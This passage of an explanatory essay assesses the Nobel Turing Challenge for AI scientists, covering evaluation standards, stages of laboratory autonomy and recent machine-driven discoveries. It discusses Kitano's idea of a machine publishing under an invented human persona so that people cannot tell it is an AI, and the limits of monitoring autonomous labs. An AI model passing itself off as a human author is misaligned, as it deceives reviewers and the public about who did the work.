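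In October 2025 Zou helped organise Agents4Science, an online conference at which AI agents were to write and review all the papers alongside human collaborators. He thinks human feedback could mostly solve the problem of language models making false statements. But if machines multiply the number of papers, people will have less time to check each one.

Research could also plausibly lose variety, because if most laboratories ask the same few models for ideas, they will tend to get similar ones. The agent in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* also produced a narrow range of ideas until its developers asked for less probable ones, so this danger depends partly on how people use the models.

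Understanding is the hardest of the three to measure. The model that predicted orbits without the laws of physics clearly produced answers without understanding them. AlphaFold is a less clear case. It predicts a protein's shape without giving a theory of how the protein folds, but biologists can use the shape to understand what the protein does. Patients may not mind if nobody can explain a treatment, since doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

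### The organisers' answer

King argues that science needs to become much more productive to deal with climate change, food shortages, antibiotic resistance, cancer and future pandemics, and that AI is the "only feasible way" to achieve this. He does not compare AI with the alternatives. Kornberg complained in Dubai that research receives far less money than it needs, which suggests that funding more human scientists would also help.

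King warns that AI Scientists could concentrate scientific power, automate error and connect a machine's reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. His remedies include rigorous evaluation and a complete record of how each result came about.

The challenge's design partly answers Messeri and Crockett's criticism about understanding. King wants machines to state their hypotheses explicitly, and the second of Kitano's two goals requires an AI Scientist to explain its discoveries. A machine that did both would give people more than a prediction. But Kitano has conceded that people might not understand the new categories of disease a machine finds, and the most successful recent systems are language models, whose workings are much harder to inspect than Adam's logic. The criticism applies better to the tools laboratories are adopting now than to the machine the organisers describe.

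### The next generation of scientists

Messeri also worries that AI is taking over tasks that junior scientists used to learn from, so they may never gain the skills to make great discoveries of their own. She doesn't think that every gain for machines is a loss for people, but she notes that research and university budgets are shrinking at the same time. Haldane similarly said that students "won't learn anything" if AI does their homework.

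Two supporters of AI gave examples of how much work it can save. Patapoutian recalled that graduate students used to spend five or six years working out the structure of a protein, which AlphaFold can now predict within minutes. A student of the chemist Gabe Gomes complained that the software took half an hour to find the transition state of a reaction, the brief arrangement of atoms between the starting materials and the product. The same problem had taken Gomes over a year when he was a graduate student.

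Students who spend a year on a problem learn how experiments go wrong and when to distrust a result, along with skills specific to their method. If a computer can do the same work in an hour, nobody needs the method any more, and it would be absurd to make students spend a year on it. Universities could teach the general skills in other ways, and students who save a year on one problem might attempt a harder one.

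The evidence so far consists mainly of such stories, which show that machines have replaced some of the work but not that young scientists have become less capable, an effect that would take years to appear. Such a decline would matter to the challenge as well as to the students, because every system described so far has relied on experienced people to choose its problems or check its results. If machines take over the training tasks long before they can work unsupervised, too few people may be left who can supervise them.

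## What would count as success

Forecasts of when a machine will meet the Nobel Turing Challenge are hard to compare, partly because the challenge has more than one criterion for success. In the 2021 article, Kitano describes the goal in one place as winning a Nobel Prize and in another as only making discoveries that deserve one. He also treats the challenge as "practically achieved" once someone has to alert the Nobel committee to possible confusion about the recipients. A machine could meet one of these criteria years before the others, or without ever meeting them.

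### Four demands on the machine

Whichever standard of success applies, Kitano requires the machine to do research at scale with a high degree of autonomy, choose its topics strategically, explain its discoveries to people, and keep making them.

Kitano sets no threshold for autonomy. He writes that some institutions may let their machines run freely, but that even then "completely autonomous may not be achievable", because the owner's intentions will influence what the machine does. Scientific American describes a system that works without human intervention, which is stricter than Kitano's wording. He allows a human expert to be one of an AI Scientist's components, as long as the expert can exchange information with the rest. This is a sensible way to build a useful machine, but it makes credit hard to assign. If a chemist inside the system has the prize-winning idea, the AI Scientist has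 made the discovery in Kitano's sense, though most people would credit the chemist.

Kitano suggests that a machine could choose topics by starting from a broad goal and looking for ways to reach it, or by building on its own earlier discoveries. Its questions could come from publications, people or a random generator, though choosing them at random would involve little strategy. Kitano's over-the-horizon problem also makes strategy difficult to judge. If nobody can tell in advance which minor result will lead to a major one, nobody can tell a wise choice of topic from a lucky one until the results are known. He mentions citation counts as a possible measure of significance but warns that they may favour short-term popularity.

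Language models can already write a fluent explanation of almost any discovery, so fluency proves little. King prefers a criterion from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, which is whether people can do something with an explanation that they couldn't do before. An experimenter could give one group of scientists the machine's explanation and another group only its result, then ask both to predict the outcomes of new experiments. If the first group does no better, they have learned nothing useful from the explanation.

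Kitano says that one discovery is not enough, but not how many would be, or over what period. Asking for more than one makes statistical sense, because a second success is much better evidence of ability than the first. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each run a machine that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a great problem by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent, and everyone will hear about the machine that did. If each machine tries two unrelated problems with the same odds, the chance that any of them solves both is only about 0.1 per cent.

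### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Kitano hopes that a machine's science will be indistinguishable from that of the best human scientists, which can mean three things. The work might be as good as the best human work, people might be unable to tell that a machine produced it, or the Nobel committee might not know whom to honour.

He illustrates the last two with Satoshi Nakamoto, the name on the 2008 paper that introduced bitcoin and the blockchain, the shared record of transactions behind it. People took the work seriously although, as far as Kitano knew in 2021, nobody had met or identified its author. He imagines a developer creating a similar persona for a machine, with an ORCID iD, the number that links researchers to their publications. A convincing virtual agent could deal with people on the machine's behalf. Kitano thinks it would be almost impossible to tell such an author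 from a person. He suggests that someone may have to build a detector for AI Scientists, like the interrogation that exposes artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

Matching the best human work and passing for a person are separate achievements. A laboratory might announce that its machine had found a treatment for Alzheimer's disease and publish a complete record of how, without deceiving anyone about who did the work. A machine that published competent but minor papers under an invented name might go undetected for years, since few people have reason to investigate who wrote a minor paper.

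The committee could be confused even when no AI is involved. If it had wanted to honour Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of bitcoin, it would not have known whom to contact, although Nakamoto was presumably a person or a group of people. A false rumour that a human author was a program could cause the same confusion.

Nakamoto's case is a poor guide to whether a machine can do great science. An owner can make a machine pass for a person largely by keeping quiet, which tests the owner's secrecy as much as the machine's ability. Such secrecy would also be hard to reconcile with the transparency that Kitano and King pledged in the Stockholm Declaration. As a compromise, judges could assess the work without knowing its author, and the owner could then open the records.

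Requiring the machine to pass for a person also conflicts with Kitano's hope for an alternative form of science. If a machine tested a million hypotheses, tried chemicals at a thousand times the usual concentration and reported every failure, its account of its methods would reveal that it wasn't human. Judges could still compare the quality of its discoveries with that of human ones, so "indistinguishable" fits comfortably with a new kind of science only if it refers to quality. Kitano doesn't insist that the machine pass for a person, and King drops imitation altogether, judging discoveries by whether they hold up under experiment, observation, replication or formal proof.

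### Whom the committee could honour

Only living people, organisations and institutions are eligible for Nobel Prizes, according to Scientific American, and in practice organisations have won only the Peace Prize. If a machine made a great discovery, the committee could honour the people who built it, those who ran it or those who confirmed its results, or it could make no award. The committee honoured two of AlphaFold's creators in 2024, but for the system rather than for a discovery the system had made.

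At the Nobel Prize Dialogue in Seoul on 20 September 2026, the physics laureate Brian Schmidt said that an AI could not win a Nobel Prize, but the medicine laureate Craig Mello suggested that it might, since the prize honours discoveries (유, 2026, *노벨상 석학들이 본 AI시대 “인류사 난제 해결할 강력한 도구”*, "The AI age as Nobel laureates see it").

Courts and journals have already considered whether a machine can be credited for its work. King notes that the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a patent cannot name an AI system as inventor, and that US guidance from 2025 also requires a human inventor. Scientific journals generally refuse to list AI systems as authors, because an author has to approve the paper and take responsibility for it. King accepts that people should remain accountable but worries that this rule could hide what a machine contributed. He would give each system a permanent identity that other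 researchers can cite, describe its part in the work, and have human guarantors answer for the paper. A prize committee would then have a better record of what the machine did, even if it could give the medal only to a person.

### The Feigenbaum test

Kitano's measure of whether a machine can pass for a top scientist comes from Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist whom the organisers invited to Rånäs. In *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003), he writes that he had always liked the Turing test because it gave the field a clear and tangible vision, was reasonably objective, and didn't require the judge to put the criteria into words. But he objected that human intelligence has many dimensions and the judge must combine them all in one verdict, so a machine that was an excellent chemist could fail because it knew too little about birthday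 parties.

Feigenbaum's alternative leaves out casual conversation. One player is an elite practitioner in a field of science, engineering or medicine, and the other is a machine. The judge, another elite practitioner in the same field, gives both players problems and asks them for explanations and theories, as one might with a colleague. The machine passes if the judge cannot pick it out more often than by chance.

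Chance allows quite a lot. Suppose a judge compares 20 pairs of answers, each with one by a person and one by a machine. A judge who guesses will get ten right on average. The probability of getting at least k right by guessing is:

P(at least k right) = [C(20, k) + C(20, k + 1) + … + C(20, 20)] / 2^20

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k comparisons out of 20. A judge who is guessing has a 5.8 per cent chance of getting 14 or more right, and a 2.1 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. The judge must therefore be right at least 15 times to rule out guessing by the usual 5 per cent standard.

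However, a score of 14 doesn't prove that the machine is indistinguishable. A judge who can spot the machine 70 per cent of the time will still score below 15 in about 58 per cent of such tests, and the machine will pass. To detect this much skill four times out of five, the organisers would need nearly 40 comparisons, or roughly 150 if the judge is right only 60 per cent of the time.

Experts can write 150 problems, but Nobel-level discoveries are much scarcer. With fewer than five comparisons, even a perfect score cannot rule out guessing at the 5 per cent level, since four correct guesses in a row happen one time in 16. A single machine discovery is therefore not enough. Asking 20 judges about the same pair wouldn't amount to 20 separate comparisons, as they might all notice the same giveaway. If a machine made one prizeworthy discovery in its field every year from 2031, the judges would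 receive the twentieth in 2050. They would also recognise most of the human discoveries in the comparison, because work of that importance is famous among experts.

The test can therefore measure expertise, since there are plenty of questions for that, but not the ability to make great discoveries. A machine can also fail by being too good. If it solves in a minute what would take any chemist a week, the judge will identify it at once. The organisers could delay its answers, but that would make it seem less capable than it is.

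### A machine-written paper in peer review

Ordinary peer review is a more practical comparison, because experts judge papers by people and machines against the same standard. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has built the AI Scientist, a program that comes up with ideas in machine learning, runs the experiments in code and writes up the results. The company submitted three papers by the program's second version to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. *GAMER PAT* (Saito and Tadika, 2025) reports that one of them passed peer review.

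The acceptance showed that a program could produce a complete paper, with an idea, an experiment and an analysis, that expert reviewers thought good enough for a workshop. Many doctoral students start with a workshop paper, so this is a real achievement for a machine, but it is far below the level of a Nobel Prize. Workshops mostly discuss early or limited work and usually accept a larger share of submissions than the main conference. If a workshop accepted half of its submissions, three papers of average quality would have a 7 in 8 chance of at least one acceptance.

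It was not a Feigenbaum test either, because the reviewers had to decide whether the paper was worth presenting, not whether a person had written it. Reviewers rarely repeat an experiment, so their approval does not establish that the result is correct. Acceptance also does not show how many drafts the program produced or how much people did to choose among them, which is the sort of hidden work King wants developers to record.

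King's more basic criticism of the program's first version is that its insights were largely incremental and closely tied to the code that people gave it to start from. He thinks scientific insight depends on noticing important anomalies and inventing new concepts, and that a program can produce papers without it. A better machine might do both of these things, but the acceptance of one paper would be weak evidence that it had.

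### King's seven criteria

King offers the most detailed standard for the challenge so far. He thinks one striking demonstration should not be enough and sets seven criteria:

- **Genuine novelty.** Nobody had the idea before. The search for earlier versions should cover papers, patents, databases and whatever information the machine could use.
- **Causal machine contribution.** The machine supplied the decisive idea and did not simply retrieve it.
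- **Documented autonomy.** A log shows who chose the problem, proposed the hypothesis, designed the experiment, repaired failures and interpreted the result.
- **Compelling evidence.** The claim has support from experiments, observations or a formal proof. Approval by another language model is insufficient.
- **Independent verification.** Other people confirm the result, preferably with different instruments and methods of analysis. Running the same program on the same equipment again shows only that it gives consistent answers.
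- **Faithful communication.** The machine reports the limits of its discovery, and its explanation matches the reasoning and evidence that produced the result.
- **Repeatability.** The system succeeds on more than one problem.

This is a considerable improvement on the confused committee, because an investigator could check whether most of the criteria were met. King distinguishes between kinds of human help, since an expert who quietly corrects the machine's reasoning reduces its scientific contribution and a technician who replaces a bottle of chemicals does not. He also wants the people running a test to record the question, the machine's configuration and their own contributions before they know the answer. Otherwise they could easily forget how much they helped, or publicise one success without mentioning many failures.

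Novelty is harder to check. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a language model's hypothesis may be an original idea, a mixture of ideas from its training data or a plausible falsehood. People often cannot trace how the model reached its hypothesis, and expert review is slow and subjective. King accepts a new combination of known facts as novel if it changes what people can predict, explain or do. This rule is reasonable because human scientists also combine what they have read, but experts will still disagree about which combinations were obvious.

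The list also omits importance, so a machine that made two small discoveries and documented them perfectly could meet all seven criteria. King clearly doesn't intend this. Elsewhere in the survey he asks for a "genuinely novel and important discovery", and significance is one of his nine dimensions for judging an AI Scientist. The other eight are correctness, novelty, autonomy, generality, efficiency, reproducibility, explanation and safety. Safety is missing from the seven criteria too, even though he says that a system which gets a correct result by breaking legal, ethical or safety rules has failed.

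King also doesn't set any pass marks. He asks for a high level of autonomy but doesn't specify which level on his own scale of 0 to 5. At level 4, the machine devises its own smaller questions within a broad field that people have chosen, while at level 5 it can also identify the important problems. Kitano's demand for strategic choice could fit either level. King would report each dimension separately, because in a single score an impressive strength could hide a dangerous weakness. This is a good way to evaluate a machine, but it doesn't settle who would declare the challenge met, or whether a machine that did brilliantly on six criteria and poorly on the seventh would meet it.

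Wei and colleagues also propose a "Nobel-Turing Test". It is looser than King's version because a mixed team of people and machines could pass it, however they divided the thinking, so a future laureate who relied heavily on AI might qualify. It is stricter because the discovery would have to bring about a paradigm shift, one of Kuhn's scientific revolutions, and many Nobel Prizes have rewarded instruments and methods that did not cause one. King's version is more useful for the Nobel Turing Challenge because it separates the machine's contribution from the human one and requires work of comparable importance, not necessarily a revolution.

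### Yin's seven rediscoveries

A standard that only a Nobel-level discovery can meet does little to help developers measure earlier progress. Xiaoxin Yin's *"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (2024) proposes easier tests, in which a machine must rediscover famous results without having learned about them from people.

| Test | What the machine can use | What it has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | Software that gives the position of any visible object in the sky at any time | Kepler's three laws, and the fact that the planets orbit the Sun |
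| Motion | The computer game Minecraft | The law of inertia and the law of acceleration under gravity |
| Vibrating strings | Simulated positions of points on many strings | The equation that governs their motion |
| Electromagnetism | A simulator of electric and magnetic fields | Maxwell's equations, or an equivalent |
| Initial value problems | Mathematical software | A numerical method at least as accurate as the standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method |
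| Data compression | A large body of text and tools for handling bits | Huffman coding |
| Sorting | Many examples of sorted lists and a programming environment | A method whose expected running time grows no faster than n log n |

Some of these require only a clever procedure. Huffman coding saves space by giving common characters shorter codes. If a text consists of four letters that make up 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of it, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 use an average of 1.75 bits per letter, while codes of equal length use 2. In the sorting test, comparing every pair in a list of n = 1,000 numbers takes 499,500 comparisons, while a good method needs roughly 10,000.

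The string test asks for a new concept as well. The machine has to find the equation:

∂²u/∂t² = c² ∂²u/∂x²

Here u is the displacement of a point on the string, t is time, x is the position along the string and c is the speed at which waves travel. Each point accelerates in proportion to how sharply the string curves there. A program that already knew calculus could calculate the acceleration and curvature and look for a formula connecting them. Yin therefore requires the machine to start without knowing calculus and expects it to invent differentiation itself. This comes closer than most tests to requiring the invention of concepts, which King regards as an unsolved problem.

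Yin's strict rule on prior knowledge is necessary because almost any large collection of human writing includes answers to the tests, such as the fact that the Earth goes round the Sun. But the rule also excludes today's leading language models, which learn from such collections. Their developers would have to train a different kind of system to take the tests, and scientists would learn little from its score about the models they actually use.

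The rule is also difficult to enforce. Yin lets the machine use SymPy, a mathematical program that can already differentiate and integrate, which undermines the ban on calculus. The Minecraft test has a different problem, because a machine can find only the laws the game's programmers put in. For example, Yin's sample code places a stone block in mid-air and checks on it a second later, but stone doesn't fall in Minecraft.

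All seven tests come from astronomy, physics, mathematics and computing. Yin leaves out chemistry, biology and geology because they depend on physical experiments or limited observations, and because the background knowledge a machine would need might contain the answer. So a machine could pass every test without showing that it could do the biomedical research Kitano wants to start with.

Kitano's more basic objection to rediscovery tests is that people have already chosen a question with a neat answer and collected the data needed to find it. A scientist working on an unsolved problem has neither advantage. Yin agrees that new discoveries are the ultimate goal, but compares demanding them now to expecting a Go program to beat the world champion before it can beat an amateur. That is a fair defence of the tests as training exercises. It is less convincing as support for his further suggestion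 that a machine that passed most of them should develop into one that makes important discoveries in the foreseeable future.

King takes a position between the two. He thinks rediscovery can help show that a system is competent but cannot show that it is creative. He prefers to give a machine only the knowledge available before a certain date and ask it to anticipate later discoveries. This would allow tests in biology and chemistry, and the machine could learn from human writing up to that date. The test could still contain clues, for instance if the people preparing it chose the data because they knew what scientists later found in it. For the Nobel Turing Challenge, King therefore insists on a problem that nobody has solved.

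## The path from laboratory tools to an autonomous scientist

Kitano doesn't expect a machine that could meet King's criteria to appear suddenly. In his 2021 article he describes a gradual path, on which laboratories first automate more of their work and then let machines make more of the decisions. It has roughly five stages:

1. A program does a single task, such as classifying images or extracting facts from papers, and a scientist gives it full instructions. Kitano thought most research use of AI was at this stage in 2021.
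2. Software that generates hypotheses works with robots that carry out complex procedures, but people define the tasks in advance. Kitano places Adam and Eve here.
3. Laboratories connect and fully automate their equipment, so that one system controls the flow of data, materials and physical actions. AI assistants handle separate tasks at first, and developers gradually join them together.
4. A person tells the system what to investigate, and it decides how. Kitano calls this stage semi-autonomous.
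5. The system also decides what to investigate.

Kitano expects the change from an automated system to an autonomous one to be among the hardest parts of the project.

### From one cell type to "cure cancer"

Kitano's instruction to turn one type of cell into another belongs to the fourth stage, but the same problem can illustrate the earlier stages. A first-stage tool might count the converted cells in microscope images. A second-stage robot could test genes that a biologist had listed. A third-stage laboratory could run such tests for many types of cell, without anyone carrying samples between machines.

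At the fourth stage, Kitano wants the machine to generate several protocols, decide which starting and target cells to try first, and choose the genes or chemicals to test and the method of analysis. At the fifth stage, the machine would have to recognise that converting cells was worth studying.

He considers "cure cancer", "increase human life span to 150 years" and "minimize climate change" too abstract, at least for early AI Scientists. Cancer is many diseases, so the machine would have to pick one and decide what counts as a cure. Testing whether a treatment could keep 80-year-olds alive to 150 would take 70 years, so the machine would need a faster measure of ageing and a good reason to trust it. Climate change depends on governments and companies, whose decisions no laboratory can test. A converted cell, by contrast, can be visible under a microscope within weeks.

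### Why automation comes first

Kitano's search requires far more experiments than people could do by hand, so a machine that plans them would be of limited use without an automated laboratory to run them. He would start by connecting and automating existing equipment. Laboratories would then replace that equipment with faster, more precise devices, such as microfluidic chips that handle tiny volumes of liquid, and add AI to each process.

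He also expects usefulness to human scientists to drive development. Public and private funders will pay for systems that help researchers, so the systems that survive will be the ones people find easy to work with. Once researchers see what the machines can do, they will ask questions that need exhaustive testing, which will create demand for better machines. Kitano predicted in 2021 that research institutions without AI Scientists would no longer be competitive "in the coming decade".

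This is a convincing account of the first four stages. A company that wants to make a protein more cheaply has good reason to pay for a machine that can work out how, but less reason to pay for one that might choose to study something else. Some laboratories may not want to go even that far. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls full autonomy an "unacceptable operational risk" at shared national facilities because failures there are so expensive, and recommends levels of autonomy at which people still supervise the machine.

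### How much of the work robots can do

Kitano expected quick progress at first, partly because of a survey of 1,628 biomedical papers. According to his article, commercially available robots could automate 86–89 per cent of the experimental protocols in those papers, but the survey's actual finding was much weaker.

In *Indicators for the use of robotic labs in basic biomedical research*, Groth and Cox (2017) listed the methods that two companies offered, or would soon offer, in robotic laboratories that customers control over the internet. They used two programs, SoDA and MetaMap, to search the text of the papers for these methods. The figure of 86–89 per cent is the share of papers that mentioned at least one of them, so a paper counted even if a robot could do only one step in ten.

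| Methods in the paper that robotic laboratories offered | Share of papers, SoDA | Share of papers, MetaMap |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 86% | 89% |
| At least half | 56% | 11% |
| At least three-quarters | 15% | 0.2% |
| All | 3% | Under 0.05% |

The lower rows probably understate what robots could do. The programs counted words such as "observation" and "mortality" as methods, and the companies' lists omitted electrophoresis, a common way of separating molecules, although machines can do it. However, the survey did not check whether a robot could move material from one step to the next.

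*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (2022) claims that laboratories can now automate almost any method a person can carry out. That may be true of separate methods, but Kitano's third stage requires a laboratory to join them into whole experiments. *Automation in the Life Science Research Laboratory*, a 2020 review, reports that the predicted robotic revolution had yet to reach most life-science laboratories.

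### A search through 200 million combinations

Kitano's example of a robot that searched for the best way to grow retinal cells shows how much a laboratory can gain by automating one process well. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022) used a humanoid laboratory robot called Maholo LabDroid to turn human stem cells into retinal pigment cells, which doctors hope to transplant. The cells turn brown as they develop, so software could score each culture from 0 to 1 by the pigmented share of its area.

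At first the robot followed the procedure that people used, and its cultures scored only 0.39 on average. The team suspected that the written procedure left out physical details of how people carried it out by hand. They chose seven settings for the robot to vary, including the concentration of one chemical, the length of an enzyme treatment and the force of the pipette that detached the cells. The ranges they allowed gave about 200 million combinations.

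The robot tested 143 of them in 111 days, or fewer than one in a million. It ran three rounds of about 48 cultures, and after each round an optimisation program used the results to choose the next set. The highest score was 0.91. When the team repeated the five best conditions, their average scores were between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.43 for the original procedure. Some decline from 0.91 was likely, because the highest of many noisy results is usually partly due to luck.

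This was a large improvement for so few experiments, although nobody knows whether a much better combination remains among the millions the robot never tried. The search also did not explain why the recipe it found works. People chose the goal, the settings, their ranges and the score, with advice from experts. They also purified the cells afterwards and checked their quality in other ways, since colour alone cannot show that a cell is fit for use. *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the work, notes that the platform needs further improvement before it can handle the whole process.

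### A laboratory run by a language model

In a larger project, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins from DNA in a mixture of chemicals and the contents of broken-up bacteria. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the process in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed each batch of mixtures. Software checked the designs and converted them into instructions for the robots, which mixed the ingredients and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein formed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch.

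In six months the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. (R&D World reports 36,000 experiments.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the lowest published cost of $698. About half of the saving came from a cheaper mixture and half from a higher yield.

GPT-5 suggested over 20 extra ingredients, whereas the program that ran the retinal-cell search could only adjust the seven settings people had chosen. Several of GPT-5's suggestions ended up in the best mixtures. Some were important in the paper that had set the previous record, which the team had not yet shown GPT-5 when it suggested them.

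People still set the goal, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and bought the new ingredients. They adjusted the chemical stocks after GPT-5 wrote in its notes that repeated tests of the same mixture varied too much. Halfway through, they switched to a different DNA design and improved the bacterial extract. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 access to the internet and the record-setting paper. Performance jumped after these changes, so it is impossible to tell how much of the final improvement was due to GPT-5. The 40 per cent figure also comes from comparing the new mixture with published results for the old one, not from retesting the old mixture with the improved extract.

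The record came from a mixture that people tested by hand in small tubes. The same mixture produced less than a tenth as much protein in the plates the robots used for most of the search, probably because less oxygen reached it. The robots could find promising mixtures, but the team needed manual tests to show that one had beaten the record.

### What still needs hands

Other self-driving laboratories have similar limits. One of the best known is A-Lab, which makes inorganic materials with robots and uses machine learning to choose and interpret its experiments. In January 2026 its researchers corrected their claims about how new the materials were and how the syntheses had turned out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) therefore cites A-Lab as evidence that the parts of such a laboratory can work together, but doesn't rely on the reported number of new materials.

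Existing systems can check an experiment for signs that something has gone wrong, but recovering from faults is still a particular weakness. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the "dark laboratory", which would run for long periods without people and deal with its own faults. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) argues that as laboratories become more complex, they will need better fault detection and ways for people to intervene.

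King adds that a machine must learn to distinguish a failed theory from a failed experiment. If yeast doesn't grow, the hypothesis may be wrong or the nutrient bottle may be empty. A robot that cannot tell the difference will reject good hypotheses, and do so faster as its laboratory speeds up. King also wants machines to recognise when an instrument is inadequate for the question, which the designers of today's laboratories mostly decide in advance.

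### Does the experimental cycle set the pace?

Kitano calls the cycle of generating and testing hypotheses the rate-limiting factor, so he thinks the speed and accuracy of experiments will determine the challenge's chance of success. OpenAI similarly writes in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) that in much of life science "the bottleneck is iteration".

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much a faster laboratory could help:

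overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/s]

Here f is the share of the total time that one part of the work takes, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. In the retinal-cell project, the robot worked for 995 hours over 185 days, or about 22 per cent of the time. Even an infinitely fast robot would have made the project at most 1.29 times as fast. The cells needed about 40 days to develop in each round, which allows only nine rounds a year. More robots could test more conditions in each round but could not make the cells grow faster.

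The protein reactions took only about 20 hours, but the work as a whole took six months, which the team organised into six main steps. Running 480 plates took time, and buying ingredients and improving the bacterial extract presumably did too. Faster robots would have sped up only some of this work.

In AI research, where many experiments are just programs, the main delay is now human work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint at Anthropic. Kitano is right that testing ideas usually takes longer than having them. But when one part of the cycle speeds up, another soon becomes the slowest, which may be cell growth or human code review.

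### Many instances, with people among them

At the end of the path, Kitano imagines a community of AI Scientists made up of many copies, or instances, with nearly identical components. Two instances could exchange findings by questioning each other, or the system could create a new instance that combined their knowledge. Each instance would build on its own earlier discoveries and so develop a speciality, much as a human scientist does.

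Google's Co-Scientist also consists of several agents, but it divides them by job, such as reviewing or ranking hypotheses. Kitano's division by subject is better suited to connecting distant fields, but its nearly identical instances may share the same faults. If they all use a language model that makes errors about a certain type of experiment, their agreement about those experiments doesn't confirm the conclusion.

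The human experts inside the system could also command and monitor it. Kitano expects most institutions to monitor their machines because large experiments are expensive. He warns that an AI Scientist could make discoveries harmful to people and the planet, and that the technology will ultimately affect national security. He says greater autonomy may require strict ethical rules and enforcement, but doesn't say who would enforce the rules. If, as he thinks, the machine's discoveries depend on how its owner uses it, monitoring by the owner would offer little protection against an owner who wanted a weapon.

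Monitoring also becomes harder as the number of experiments grows. Nobody could carefully review 29,527 mixtures. In the protein project, software rejected designs that broke rules such as those on plate layout, controls and volumes, and the robots could use only the ingredients people had supplied. These limits work in a narrow field, but a machine that chose its own questions would need a much wider range of materials, and the rules would have to cover uses that nobody had foreseen.

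Kitano thinks the researchers who run an AI Scientist should keep the intellectual property, because they decide to use it, monitor its progress and take responsibility for the outcome. Patent offices might disagree, since deciding to run a machine may not count as inventing what it finds. Kitano also expects some owners to isolate their machines to protect data and discoveries. But he relies on exchange between machines for discoveries that connect distant fields, and isolation would limit that exchange.

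### Autonomy came first on computers

Kitano's order of automation before autonomy has not held everywhere. Language-model agents now carry out long computational projects, while even Ginkgo's laboratory needs people to load it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and came close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

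For research whose experiments are programs, a computer is already an automated laboratory. Automation came decades before autonomy there too, since autonomy had to wait until language models could plan the work. Biology is the exception to this order. Co-Scientist can propose hypotheses that people then test by hand, so machines have gained some autonomy over one part of the research cycle before laboratories have automated the rest. Kitano partly allowed for this, since he expected hypothesis generators to help researchers even without large-scale experiments.

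His stages therefore make more sense for each field separately than for science as a whole. Even within one field they are hard to apply, because he gives no dates and no thresholds for moving from one stage to the next. The protein project resembles the fourth stage, since people set a goal and GPT-5 chose the experiments, but it falls short of the third, because the laboratory automated only one type of experiment and still needed manual help. A threshold for the third stage might be a minimum share of experiments, across a stated range of methods, that a laboratory completes without manual help.

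### Rival scales of autonomy

Later scales have clearer definitions but can rate the same laboratory differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* uses five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars and places both Adam and A-Lab at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* puts A-Lab at level 5, full autonomy. On King's scale, both laboratories would fit level 3, because people set their questions.

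Researchers also disagree about how to classify systems that do no laboratory work. Wei and colleagues place Robin, a group of agents that proposed a new use for an existing drug, at the third of their four levels, which they call "full agentic discovery". King points out that Robin has no fully automated way to carry out experiments. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) avoids this confusion by giving systems that can use software but cannot act physically a separate level. It also requires a system to demonstrate its autonomy in practice, including recovery from errors, so a good plan from a language model is not enough.

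King advises scoring autonomy separately from significance. A level 3 system might make a great discovery, and a level 5 system might produce only trivial or incorrect work, so reaching the last stage of Kitano's path would not show that a machine had met the challenge.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share had reached 26 per cent, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs an independent check. The rise is still striking, but it doesn't mean that research has sped up by the same amount. If the 26 per cent were a share of total research time and Claude reduced it to zero, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, according to Amdahl's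 law.

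## Recent machine discoveries measured against the challenge

By December 2026, AI systems had contributed to discoveries far more important than Adam's findings about yeast genes. The biggest were in mathematics, which lay outside Kitano's original goal and has no Nobel Prize. Claims from biology, where he wanted to start, were smaller and harder to confirm. King's criteria of novelty, machine contribution, autonomy, verification and repeatability help show how much of each discovery came from the machine.

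### A new use for a glaucoma drug

FutureHouse, Sam Rodriques's laboratory, used its system Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. Pigment cells in the retina, the same type that the robot Maholo grew in Japan, swallow and digest worn-out material from neighbouring light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis. *Robin* (2025) describes how the system proposed strengthening this process with ROCK inhibitors, drugs that block an enzyme involved in cell shape and movement. People ran the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested what to test next. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma, increased phagocytosis more than any other compound they tested.

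The idea was new only in a narrow sense. Other researchers had suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, in which abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina. FutureHouse claims that Robin was the first to propose them for the dry form because of their effect on phagocytosis. Its team describes such hypotheses as combining insights already in the literature, so the discovery is similar in kind to Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs.

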